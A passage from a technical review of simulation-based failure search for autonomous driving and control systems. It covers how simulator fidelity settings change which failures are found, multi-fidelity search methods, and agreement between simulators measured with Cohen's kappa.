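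Conditioning on failure also makes independent settings related. A braking run with a friction of 0.60 fails only if the delay exceeds 0.526 s, while one with a friction of 0.56 fails at any delay. Among the failures, higher friction therefore goes with longer delay, and ordinary Sobol indices no longer divide the variance into separate contributions. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) uses Shapley effects for correlated inputs. A setting's Shapley effect is the share of variance removed by learning its value, averaged over all the orders in which the settings could be learned. The shares always add up to 100 per cent. When settings are independent, the method splits each interaction equally among the settings involved, which gives friction 80 per cent and delay 20 per cent of the variance in the braking verdict.

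An alternative is to estimate the worst case directly. Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming*, run the simulator in blocks with random disturbances, keep the highest cost from each block and fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima. If the fitted distribution has an upper limit, that limit estimates the worst possible cost. This works when extreme runs are more severe versions of ordinary ones. In the lidar example, however, 500 runs would miss the failure about 61 per cent of the time, and the fit would then put the worst margin near 1 m, which would count as a comfortable pass.

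## How settings change which failures a search finds

The measures described so far compare runs whose scenarios and disturbances are fixed in advance or randomly sampled. In a validation campaign, a search algorithm usually chooses them based on the results of earlier runs. Changing a simulator setting can therefore change which tests are run as well as their results.

### Replay, adaptation and repeated search

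Replaying a recorded failure at θ1 shows whether it still occurs. Repeating the search from scratch at θ1, with the same algorithm and budget, shows whether the team would have found the failure there. Either test can produce the failure when the other does not.

Suppose one type of failure fills 1 per cent of the search space at θ0 and 0.5 per cent at θ1. A random search of 200 tests has an 87 per cent chance of finding it at θ0 and a 63 per cent chance at θ1. A failure recorded in the middle of the region at θ0 still occurs when replayed at θ1, but more than a third of searches at θ1 miss this type of failure.

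Conversely, a failure can disappear on replay even though a new search still finds a similar one. The braking car's collision at a friction coefficient of 0.58 disappears on replay at 0.59, where the car stops with 6 cm to spare. But a search at 0.59 that can also vary the car's speed finds a collision at 15.1 m/s, compared with 15 m/s in the original.

Most searches are guided by the safety margin, moving towards lower values, and a simulator setting can change where they end up. If a simulator rounds distances to 0.1 m, many small changes in a disturbance leave the margin the same, so the algorithm cannot determine which direction is worse. The failures may all still exist, but the margin no longer guides the search towards them.

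Adaptation falls between replay and a full search. It starts from the recorded failure and searches locally for a similar one at θ1. A statement that 80 per cent of failures carried over to new settings is therefore incomplete, because it may mean that 80 per cent failed again on replay, that a local search found a similar failure near 80 per cent of them, or that a new search found 80 per cent of them independently.

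The comparison also needs to define the search budget as either a number of runs or an amount of computing time. If runs at θ1 are four times as fast, giving both searches the same number of runs isolates the effect of the changed margins, while giving them the same computing time shows what a team would find in practice.

### Jumps between failure types

A search for the most likely failure returns only one trajectory, so a small change in a simulator setting can make it return a completely different one. Suppose a system can fail in two ways. The most likely failure of type A, a late detection, has a log-likelihood of −12.0. The most likely failure of type B, in which a pedestrian turns back, has a log-likelihood of −12.3. If a changed setting lowers A to −12.5 and does not affect B, the search returns B, which has a different remedy, even though the highest log-likelihood has fallen by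 only 0.3.

In general, the value a perfect search reports is

V(θ) = max over i of L_i(θ)

where L_i is the log-likelihood of the most likely failure of type i. If every L_i changes smoothly with θ, so does their maximum, apart from a kink where two types are level. The trajectory that attains the maximum jumps at the kink. Here the jump occurs as soon as A has lost more than its lead of 0.3 over B.

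Type A is still a failure after the change, with 61 per cent of its earlier probability density. A team that saw only the two search results might conclude that the new setting had removed A and created B. Reporting the most likely failure of each type at both settings prevents this mistake. The team could not catch it by checking the best value, V, which barely changes when the two types swap ranks.

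### Searches that exploit simulator errors

A random sample of runs includes a simulator's errors in proportion to how often they occur, but a search for low margins selects runs in which the error makes the system look worse, even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose the margins in a reference simulator are normally distributed with mean 3 m and standard deviation 1 m. A second simulator that uses less compute adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m.

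Among scenarios whose margin in the cheaper simulator is exactly zero, the average reference margin is 0.6 m, and only 9 per cent fail in the reference. Among those with a margin of −1 m, the average reference margin is −0.2 m, and 67 per cent fail. Runs that barely fail in the cheaper simulator are therefore the failures least likely to recur in the reference. A search for the most likely failure tends to return these runs, because failing by a larger margin usually requires less probable disturbances.

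Errors that occur only in certain states can attract a search more strongly. In the robot simulations described earlier, contact sometimes threw a can aside at several metres per second. If ordinary disturbances can trigger such a jump, the resulting failure has a high likelihood. A search that maximises likelihood will then favour it over real failures that need unusual disturbances, and most of the failures it reports may be spurious.

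Rerunning the reported failures in the reference simulation shows which ones are spurious. Because this only checks failures the search returned, finding the ones it missed requires a separate search in the reference simulation.

### Comparing two sets of failures

When each search returns many failures, the comparison starts by grouping them into types. A clustering algorithm can do this with one of the trajectory distances from the previous section. The algorithm should cluster the failures from both settings together, because clustering them separately may produce different boundaries between types.

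Suppose a search at θ0 returns 14 failures of type A and 6 of type B, while a search at θ1 returns 5 of A, 12 of B and 3 of a new type, C. Three measures describe the difference:

- Cluster overlap is the number of types found at both settings divided by the number found at either, here 2/3.
- Coverage is the share of failures at one setting that have a failure at the other within a chosen distance. If only the C failures lack such a neighbour, coverage is 100 per cent for the θ0 failures and 85 per cent for the θ1 failures.
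- The distributions over types are 70, 30 and 0 per cent at θ0 and 25, 60 and 15 per cent at θ1. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 45 per cent, the smallest share of failures that would have to change type to make the distributions equal.

All three depend on how finely the analyst divides failure types. With a coarse enough tolerance, every failure falls into one cluster and the overlap is always complete, so the results are worth reporting at several tolerances.

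Changing the search's random seed can also change which failures it finds. Many algorithms start with random tests and make random choices afterwards. If a search ends at a type A failure 60 per cent of the time and at type B otherwise, two searches with identical settings but different seeds disagree 48 per cent of the time. Using the same search seed at θ0 and θ1 gives both searches the same first tests, but guided searches soon choose different tests because the earlier results differ.

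Repeating the search with several seeds at each setting shows whether the failures found differ more between settings than between seeds. Each search counts as one observation in this comparison, even if it finds 20 failures. Those failures are not independent, because a guided search returns to areas where it has already found failures.

A permutation test fits this design. It shuffles the setting labels among the searches and checks how often the relabelled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With three searches at each of two settings, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. If swapping the two groups leaves the measure unchanged, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four searches per setting, the minimum falls to 2/70, or about 0.029.

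### Searching two simulators at once

A single search can look for differences directly, instead of comparing the results of two searches. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran two aircraft simulators side by side. The simulators were identical except that one used ACAS X and the other used TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace. At every step, the search sent the same random seed to both.

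At the end of the ACAS X simulation, the reward is the same as in adaptive stress testing. For TCAS, the signs are reversed, so the reward falls by R_E after a near mid-air collision and rises by the miss distance d₂ otherwise. Each earlier step changes the reward by log p₁ + log p₂, the sum of the log-likelihoods of what happened in the two simulations. The reward is therefore highest for probable encounters that ACAS X fails to resolve and TCAS resolves by a wide margin.

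The researchers searched 2,700 encounters drawn from a statistical model of American air traffic. Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as ordinary adaptive stress testing. They kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and those 28 paths came from only 10 encounters.

In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other, each with a vertical speed of more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued level-off instructions to both, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots' responses took effect. It then strengthened its original instructions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely.

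The published study does not compare simulator settings, but its design could do so by running the same system under test in two simulators, one at θ0 and the other at θ1. With θ0 as the reference, the search could look for spurious failures, which occur only at θ1, or missed failures, which occur only at θ0. One setting worth testing this way is the aircraft simulator's update rate. The simulator updates positions once per second, so in an encounter like the one above, the vertical separation can change by more than 140 feet between updates, which exceeds the 100-foot limit for a near mid-air collision.

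As in replay, shared seeds are not enough, so the search would need to tie its random numbers to events or physical time. If the two settings have different time steps, the sum log p₁ + log p₂ gives more weight to the simulator with more steps, so it would be better to count the likelihood of each physical disturbance once.

A search for differences between two simulators will also find flaky tests, whose results vary between runs even when the settings are the same. A control search that uses θ0 in both simulators measures this effect. If the simulator is deterministic, the control search finds no differences.

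This method cannot measure the share of failures that carry over, because it searches only for failures that do not. The figure of 28 paths out of 27,000 is also not an estimate of how often ACAS X does worse than TCAS, because the search chose the paths for their high rewards.

### Adapting a failure to finer settings

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) proposes a way to reuse failures from a simulator that takes little compute. The method first runs adaptive stress testing at coarse settings until it finds a failure. It then uses the backward algorithm, a training method that works from the end of a recorded example towards its beginning.

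The algorithm starts the fine simulator ten steps before the end of the recorded failure and trains a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a failure from there. The network's choices are partly random, so it can depart from the recording. Once the network finds a failure, the algorithm moves the starting point back four steps and trains again, continuing towards the start of the scenario. If training reaches its limit without finding a failure, the algorithm moves the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, it rejects the recorded failure as spurious. Rejection often takes little computation because the first attempts simulate only the last few steps.

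In the first four experiments, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s approaches a pedestrian crossing. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure. In the third row, the coarse simulator omits a filter that smooths the pedestrian's measured position and speed. "Loaded network" means that training started from the network learned at the coarse settings.

| Coarse simulator | Coarse steps | Fine steps, new network | Fine steps, loaded network | Fine steps, direct search |
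|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No smoothing filter | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Simple noise instead of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

In a fifth experiment, the method adapted a failure from the researchers' own simulator to DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by Nvidia. This took 4,060 steps and ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours.

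Whether the method saves time overall depends on how long the coarse steps take. Without the smoothing filter, the search used 112,000 coarse steps and saved 26,200 fine ones with a new network, so it saves time only if a coarse step takes less than 23 per cent as long as a fine one. Loading the network reduced the number of fine steps in all three cases where it was possible, but Koren and his co-authors saw other cases in which a loaded network never found a failure and a new one did. They suspect that training at the coarse settings had left the network too little randomness to explore.

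The method adapted the recorded failure in all five experiments, but with only one recorded failure per experiment, a true success rate as low as 55 per cent would still be compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence. The result also measures adaptation, not replay. In the time-step experiment, the researchers repeated each coarse disturbance five times to fill the finer steps. Under independent Gaussian noise, an error of one standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 if it lasts one step and by 2.5 if it lasts five, so the starting example was already less probable at the fine setting.

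The experiments also show how far a search can be from the most likely failure. Under the method's reward formula, a failure's final reward is its log-likelihood. At the same fine settings, the backward algorithm's failures scored between 3.5 and 125 higher than those from direct search. Even a gap of 3.5 means that one failure's density is 33 times the other's. The 0.3 lead between two failure types in the example above is much smaller than these gaps, so finding a different failure after changing the settings may only mean that one of the searches stopped too early.

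Koren and colleagues warn that starting a search from failures found in a coarse simulator biases it against failures that occur only in the fine simulator. They consider this bias acceptable when a team wants to find one likely and instructive failure, but not when it wants to estimate the failure probability.

### Bayesian search across settings

The backward algorithm finishes using the coarse simulator before it starts using the fine one, whereas multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation switches between them throughout the search. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) applies the second method to three simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft.

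Their method fits a Gaussian process to the margins of earlier runs. This is a statistical model that predicts the margin of an untried test and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction. It links the two simulators by

ρ_high(x) = η · ρ_low(x) + gap(x)

where η is a constant and the gap is a second Gaussian process. For each possible test and simulator, the algorithm estimates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest high-fidelity margin lies. It divides this by the cost of the run and chooses the highest value.

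This works better when the difference between the coarse and accurate margins varies smoothly. In the braking example, explicit Euler lowers the margin by about vh/2, where v is the speed and h the time step, so the difference is nearly linear in v and a few accurate runs are enough to learn it. If a coarse setting makes the car choose a different gap in traffic, the margin jumps, and a smooth model learned elsewhere predicts the jump badly.

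The researchers created the low-fidelity version by either adding noise to the state or rounding it to two decimal places. Their method needed about 10 to 24 per cent fewer high-fidelity runs than Bayesian optimisation in the high-fidelity simulator alone, averaged over 15 random seeds. The type of simplification affected the failures found. In the landing task, the lowest margin averaged −0.55 for the high-fidelity search, −0.49 for the mixed search with rounding and −0.36 for the mixed search with noise.

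The follow-up study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), added three driving tasks and a medium-fidelity simulator. It also reran low-fidelity failures at high fidelity to measure the share that recurred. The share of reported failures that were real was higher in mixed-fidelity searches than in searches at low or medium fidelity alone, by about 26 per cent in the pole task, 30 per cent in the landing task and 12 per cent in the highway task. The gains were larger in the merging and roundabout tasks.

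Part of the improvement may be automatic, because failures found at high fidelity are real by definition, and the researchers' explanation of the highway results suggests that these count towards the share of real failures. In the pole task, the two-level search made 23 per cent of its runs at high fidelity. If 23 per cent of the reported failures also came from high-fidelity runs, and half of the low-fidelity failures were real, the share would rise from 50 to about 62 per cent with no improvement in the low-fidelity failures.

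The low-fidelity settings in these tasks also change the situation being simulated, not just how accurately it is computed. The low-fidelity pole task uses half the force of the high-fidelity one, and the low-fidelity landing task has no wind. Low-fidelity runs in both tasks are also shorter, 150 steps instead of 450 for the pole. Since the margin is the lowest value over a run, shortening a run can hide a failure but cannot create one. Several settings change at once in every task, so the results do not show which of them made failures disappear.

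Shahrooei and colleagues report that the mixed searches reduced the weighted running time per real failure by between 3 and 70 per cent, depending on the task and the number of simulators. They multiply the ratio of two simulators' running times by the similarity of their trajectories, so a coarse simulator that is 20 times as fast but has a similarity of 0.5 counts as only 10 times as fast. This weighting discourages the algorithm from using inaccurate simulators, but it means that the reductions don't measure computing time alone. In four of the five tasks, the high-fidelity search found more real failures than the mixed searches in the same number of runs.

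### Learning the settings together with the scenarios

These methods require a team to choose the coarse settings in advance, whereas *SAVME* learns them during the search. In each training iteration, Schlichting and colleagues draw a scenario and a combination of the 16 settings, then run the scenario at the drawn settings and at the reference settings. The combination counts as a success if both runs give the same verdict and the run at the drawn settings takes no more than a fixed fraction of the reference time. The scenario counts as a success if the car fails at the reference settings.

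For every possible value of each setting, the method counts successes and failures. These counts define a beta distribution over the value's probability of success. To choose a value, the method draws a random number from each distribution and takes the value with the highest draw. This rule, Thompson sampling, favours values that have worked well but continues to try those with few results. The method learns the scenario parameters in the same way.

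After 500 iterations on eight scenario types, the researchers evaluated the learned settings and scenarios in 100 runs for each time limit. The baseline drew scenarios at random and used the reference settings.

| Time limit (share of reference time) | Runs counted as true failures | Actual time | Failures per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 9.3 times |
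| 0.3 | 74% | 25% | 18.0 times |
| 0.2 | 29% | 22% | 7.9 times |

The 18-fold gain came from settings that needed less compute, which made runs about four times as fast, and from better scenarios, which raised the share of runs with failures by a factor of about 4.4. The looser limit of 0.4 allows everything that 0.3 allows, so its lower share of failures is probably due to variation between training runs.

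The arithmetic of the gains implies that the second column is a share of all runs, not of the failures at the learned settings. It therefore gives only a lower bound on the share of those failures that also occurred at the reference settings. That bound is 74 per cent at a time limit of 0.3, 41 per cent at 0.4 and 29 per cent at 0.2.

These lower limits are weak evidence that the learned settings are accurate. If 74 per cent of the chosen scenarios fail at the reference settings, a simulator in which the car always crashes also agrees with the reference in 74 per cent of runs. As the search concentrates on scenarios that fail, training increasingly favours settings that produce failures, whatever their cause.

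Some of the learned settings are coarse enough that they could create failures that don't occur in the reference simulation. All three time limits led to a simulation rate of 2 updates per second instead of 10, so a car driving at 50 km/h travels almost 7 metres between updates. With the strictest limit, the simulated lidar could not register anything closer than 13.57 m. Testing the learned settings on scenarios that pass in the reference simulation would show how many failures the settings create.

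The learned values also do not show which settings matter, because a setting that does not affect the verdict can end up at any value. Only three of the 16 settings (the simulation rate, camera shadows and the lidar's ambient effects) had the same learned value for all three time limits. The method learns each setting separately, so it cannot detect that two simplifications are harmless individually but not together. Schlichting and his co-authors acknowledge that this independence assumption may be too simple.

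They also tested whether the settings transfer to new situations. In two other types of scenario, starting from the learned distribution of settings instead of a uniform one increased the rate of learning by 50 to 100 per cent.

### Varying the frame rate

MFBO-Drive varies only the simulator's frame rate, which makes its results easier to interpret. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues ran MetaDrive at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second. Computing time is proportional to the frame rate.

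The researchers first ran 1,000 random scenarios at all four rates and compared the driving scores at neighbouring rates. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with every collision. In 92.5 per cent of scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05. They found no visible feature, such as the shape of the road, that distinguished the other 7.5 per cent.

They also ran 9,729 scenarios twice at 60 frames per second, and the two runs differed in 1.52 per cent of them. Even if every such difference were large, three comparisons per scenario would produce sensitive results in at most about 4.6 per cent of scenarios. The observed figure was 7.5 per cent.

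The 92.5 per cent covers all scenarios, including those in which the car drives without trouble, so it does not measure the share of failures that carry over. The threshold also hides changes in low-scoring scenarios. Each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. The first collision in a perfect run therefore lowers the score by 0.4, but if the car completes only a tenth of its route, a new collision lowers it by at most 0.04, which would count as no change.

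MFBO-Drive predicts scores with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A Gaussian process failed at this task because each scenario consists of 461 numbers, many of which represent categories such as the type of road. MFBO-Drive chooses a scenario by its predicted score at 60 frames per second, then runs it at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is close enough to the one at 60.

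In preliminary tests, the standard multi-fidelity method relied too heavily on low-fidelity runs and settled on misleading scenarios. MFBO-Drive therefore forces a run at the highest frame rate with a probability of 10 per cent. Probabilities between 0 and 50 per cent did not significantly change the final result, but some searches without forced runs were unstable, and the search was less efficient at 50 per cent.

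The researchers compared MFBO-Drive with random search and with Bayesian optimisation at 60 frames per second. They repeated each search 50 times, each time with a budget equal to 100 runs at the highest frame rate. They measured regret, the difference between the score of the scenario found and the worst score among 100,000 scenarios run beforehand. Over the whole search, MFBO-Drive did 16.8 per cent better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Its advantage was significant after a sixth of the budget but had disappeared by the end.

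*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that multi-fidelity methods depend on scenario parameters fixed in advance. A search can find only failures that those parameters can describe, whatever the frame rate. The same limit applies when the levels of fidelity are separate simulators, as in the work of Sorokin and colleagues.

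The two Bayesian searches ended with equal regret, so using low frame rates did not noticeably reduce the severity of the worst scenario found. The searches may still have found different types of failure. One could end with a car leaving its lane in a curve and the other with a collision at a roundabout, and their regret would be equal if the two scenarios had the same score. To check this, Osikowicz and colleagues could cluster the scenarios from each method's 50 repeated searches by type and compare how often each type occurs.

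## Agreement between different simulators

Most of the studies described so far changed settings within one simulator. A team can also run the same scenarios in two different simulators and compare the verdicts, but this changes many settings at once. When Sorokin and colleagues moved Autoware Mini from CARLA to a simpler simulator, true obstacle positions replaced the lidar data and a kinematic bicycle model replaced rigid-body physics. Comparing the verdicts shows how much they depend on the simulator, but a changed verdict could be due to either replacement or to both together.

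To find which setting makes two simulators disagree, a team has to test intermediate versions that change only some of the settings. For example, it could keep CARLA's physics but give the driving program true positions instead of lidar data. If the verdict changes, the difference in sensing is enough to cause the disagreement. None of the four studies discussed below ran such tests, so their explanations of disagreements are conjectures.

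### Aligning the scenarios

A comparison is only meaningful if both simulators run the same test. Simulators usually have different maps, coordinates, vehicles and clocks, so researchers have to translate each scenario. In studies of lane keeping, they describe a road as a list of control points and draw a smooth curve through them, so that each simulator can build the same road. They then convert units, angles and starting positions.

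A team can check the translation by comparing the motion of everything that the system under test does not control, as Sorokin and colleagues did for the pedestrian in their Autoware tests. The car's own path is less suitable for this check because a difference there may be the effect that the study is meant to measure.

A translation error can look like sensitivity to the simulator. Suppose one simulator places the obstacle in the braking example 27 m from the car's front bumper, while another places it 27 m from the car's centre, which is 2 m further back. The car in the second simulator has only 25 m to stop, so its margin falls from 0.39 m to −1.61 m and it collides, even though both simulators compute the same physics. Comparing the free distance at the start of the two runs would reveal the error.

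In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) moved tests of PeVi, a system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver, from one commercial simulator, PreScan, to another, Pro-SiVIC. Aligning the two took considerable engineering during a two-month research visit. The researchers removed buildings and shadows to leave less to match, but some differences remained. PreScan's pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps hers like a sprinter. In Pro-SiVIC, mountains also hide the horizon. Any of these differences could affect a system that recognises people in camera images.

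Timing was also a problem because Pro-SiVIC, unlike PreScan, does not exchange data with PeVi synchronously. It broadcasts its sensor data every 40 ms, and PeVi missed about one message in five. Some gaps between messages therefore doubled to 80 ms, long enough for a car at 25 m/s, the highest speed tested, to travel 2 m. The researchers ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most frequent result and concluded that the lost messages had not affected it.

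A driving system that is a neural network needs training on images from each simulator being compared. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, found that the driving network TCP, pre-trained in CARLA, failed consistently in the three simulators they wanted to compare. They retrained it on data from all three, because otherwise the tests would have measured its reaction to unfamiliar images. They could not run all three simulators on the same hardware, because one, BeamNG, needed a Windows computer and another, Udacity, would run only on their Linux laptop.

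### Similar totals, different failures

Borg and colleagues searched for dangerous scenarios separately in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. They ran the search 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes each time, and every run returned ten scenarios. All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss. The researchers counted a scenario as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, which happened in 229 of the 400 PreScan scenarios and 236 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios.

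The researchers fitted decision trees to find the conditions under which PeVi failed, and the trees for the two simulators were quite different despite these similar totals. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations occurred when the car was travelling faster than 18.9 m/s. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations depended on the pedestrian's direction and walking speed instead. The only condition common to both was a car speed of 20 m/s or more, at which PeVi failed every test. Engineers would therefore have looked for the fault in different places depending on which simulator they used.

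The researchers then replayed each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other one:

| Scenarios found in | Violation in both | Only in PreScan | Only in Pro-SiVIC | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 | 151 | 38 | 133 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 0 | 24 | 164 |

Only about a third of the violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, whereas 90 per cent of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car no longer came dangerously close to the pedestrian. In the other 45 it still did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

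Agreement between the simulators also depended on the measure used. When the researchers replayed the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's smallest distance from PeVi's warning area changed by 1 m or less in 348 of 400 cases, but the smallest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 cases. The time to collision comes from the simulated sensor and is set to 4 seconds if the sensor detects nothing, so one missed detection can change it completely.

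Borg and colleagues recommend guiding searches with measures such as distances, which depend little on a simulator's internal models. This should make results more consistent across simulators. But if the simulators differ mainly in their sensors, some of that consistency arises because the measures don't capture the sensor differences.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of scenarios that get the same verdict in both simulators. Like the flip rate, it is misleading when failures are rare. In the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 tests fail in each set of runs but no test fails in both, 96 per cent of the verdicts agree.

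Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated but each simulator kept its own failure rate. With failure rates f₁ and f₂,

p_e = f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for agreement below chance. In the example, both failure rates are 0.02, so p_e is 0.9608 and kappa is −0.02.

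Borg and colleagues do not report kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts. For the scenarios found in PreScan, the verdicts match in 211 of 400 cases, or 52.8 per cent. The failure rates are 57.3 per cent in PreScan and 29 per cent in Pro-SiVIC, which gives an expected chance agreement of 47.0 per cent and a kappa of 0.11. For the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC, kappa is 0.88. The two simulators and PeVi were the same in both cases, so the difference in kappa comes from how the search chose the scenarios.

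SimFusion shows even more clearly that two simulators can agree on most verdicts but rarely both report a failure. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator. Some scenarios tested Autoware Mini, and the others tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, on a highway in CommonRoad and BeamNG. The verdicts agreed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, but both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios.

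The paper does not give the full table of outcomes, but it can be reconstructed from a footnote. For one system, 6.5 per cent of the low-fidelity failures were also failures at high fidelity, and 11.3 per cent of the high-fidelity failures were also failures at low fidelity. For every joint failure there were therefore about 14.4 failures at low fidelity only and 7.8 at high fidelity only. Of the low-fidelity passes, 81.9 per cent were also passes at high fidelity, which implies 35.5 joint passes for every joint failure. Joint failures are then 1.7 per cent of the total, which matches the reported figure, and the verdicts agree in 62 per cent of scenarios.

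The footnote evidently swaps the two systems' labels. The ratios it labels Autoware imply 62 per cent agreement, which is the figure reported for FrenetiX, and the ratios it labels FrenetiX imply 78.5 per cent, which is the figure reported for Autoware. The table below uses the corrected labels. Its cells and kappa values are calculated from the published ratios, with small rounding errors.

| Outcome | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
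|---|---|---|
| Pass in both simulators | 76.8% | 60.5% |
| Failure in both | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Failure at low fidelity only | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Failure at high fidelity only | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.04 | −0.13 |

Neither kappa indicates better agreement than chance. For Autoware, 9 per cent of the scenarios that failed at low fidelity also failed at high fidelity, compared with 6 per cent of those that passed at low fidelity. A low-fidelity failure barely helped to predict a high-fidelity one. For FrenetiX, the figures are 7 and 18 per cent, so scenarios that failed at low fidelity were less likely to fail at high fidelity than those that passed.

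The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of disagreement was more common. According to the footnote's formulas and the table, failures found only at low fidelity outnumbered those found only at high fidelity. The main text says the opposite. If the main text is right, the two disagreement rows in the table should be swapped. Kappa would stay the same, because the swap only exchanges the two simulators' failure rates.

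The kappa values are also imprecise. Only about ten of the 592 scenarios were joint failures. If each system accounted for half of the scenarios, the standard error of kappa would be about 0.1. The data therefore rule out strong agreement but not slight agreement.

The 592 scenarios also do not represent natural driving. Sorokin and colleagues generated them by random sampling and by searching for dangerous situations, to get enough failures to study. In ordinary traffic, most scenarios would pass in both simulators, so raw agreement would probably be much higher even if the simulators agreed no better about failures.

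Flaky tests limit how high kappa can be. Suppose 90 per cent of tests always pass and the other 10 per cent fail half the time. If a team runs all the tests twice in the same simulator, 95 per cent of the verdicts agree, but kappa is only 0.47. Two simulators with a kappa of 0.47 would then agree as well as one simulator agrees with itself. Sorokin and colleagues report no substantial flakiness in preliminary experiments, so flakiness probably does not explain their low kappa values.

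### Using two simulators to predict a third

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict failures in a digital twin of a 1:16-scale electric car. A digital twin is a simulator built to reproduce one particular vehicle, and the paper calls the two general-purpose simulators, used together, "digital siblings". Companies that test driving software for others often have no access to a digital twin of the vehicle, so predicting its results from cheaper simulators would be useful.

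The researchers tested three neural networks that steer a car along a two-lane road. They made the road look the same in all three simulators, ran each simulator at 20 frames per second and trained the networks on equal numbers of images from each. They also trained a second version of each network on images that another program had altered to look like photographs, for a total of six networks.

The researchers used a search to generate roads separately in each sibling, then ran each sibling's roads in the other. They grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature, calculated the share that failed in each group in each sibling, and multiplied the two shares to predict failures in the twin. For example, roads with three bends and a curvature of 0.25 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the product was zero, and none of them failed in the twin.

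For four of the six networks, the product correlated better with the twin's failure rates than either sibling's rates did. The largest improvement was for Dave-2, trained on the altered images, with a correlation of 0.39 for BeamNG alone, 0.38 for Udacity alone and 0.46 for the product. Other improvements were tiny, such as from 0.417 to 0.422. For one network, the product did worse than both siblings.

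The researchers also compared the twin's failures with how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in the two siblings, which they combined by taking the smaller deviation. For all six networks, the combined deviation correlated with the twin's failures less well than the better sibling's deviation did, but better than the worse sibling's. If a team doesn't know which of two simulators is better, combining them protects it from relying on the worse one.

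Multiplying failure shares can also suggest agreement where there is none. If half the roads in a group fail in BeamNG and half fail in Udacity, the product is 25 per cent whether the same roads fail in both simulators or no road does. The researchers ran every road in both simulators, so they could have counted joint failures directly.

### Searching for failures shared by several simulators

The digital siblings method compares the simulators only after the searches have finished, so each search can spend much of its time on failures that occur in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* proposes MultiSim, which runs every scenario in two simulators during the search to find simulator-agnostic failures, meaning those that also occur in other simulators with equivalent capabilities.

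Sorokin and colleagues applied it to three lane-keeping networks. A road has ten variables, five angles and five segment lengths, and a run fails if the car strays more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane. For each road, the search considers four numbers:

- the car's largest deviation in one simulator;
- its largest deviation in the other simulator;
- the difference between the two deviations;
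- the distance between this road and earlier ones, which encourages variety.

The search scores each road on four numbers: the car's deviation from the centre of its lane in each of the two simulators, the difference between those deviations, and how new the road is. It favours large deviations, small differences and new roads, and keeps a road if no other road is at least as good on all four numbers and better on one. This rule can keep harmless roads. If the car stays near the centre of its lane in both simulators, the difference may be close to zero, so a road on which the car fails in both by slightly different amounts can be worse on that number and would not replace the harmless one. MultiSim's final report includes only roads on which the car failed in both simulators.

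To check the results, the researchers grouped the failing roads by curvature and number of turns, and picked three from each group. They ran each road five times in the simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if it occurred in all five runs. This rule is strict because a road that fails 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance of failing all five. For searches in a single simulator, a failure had to recur in both of the others.

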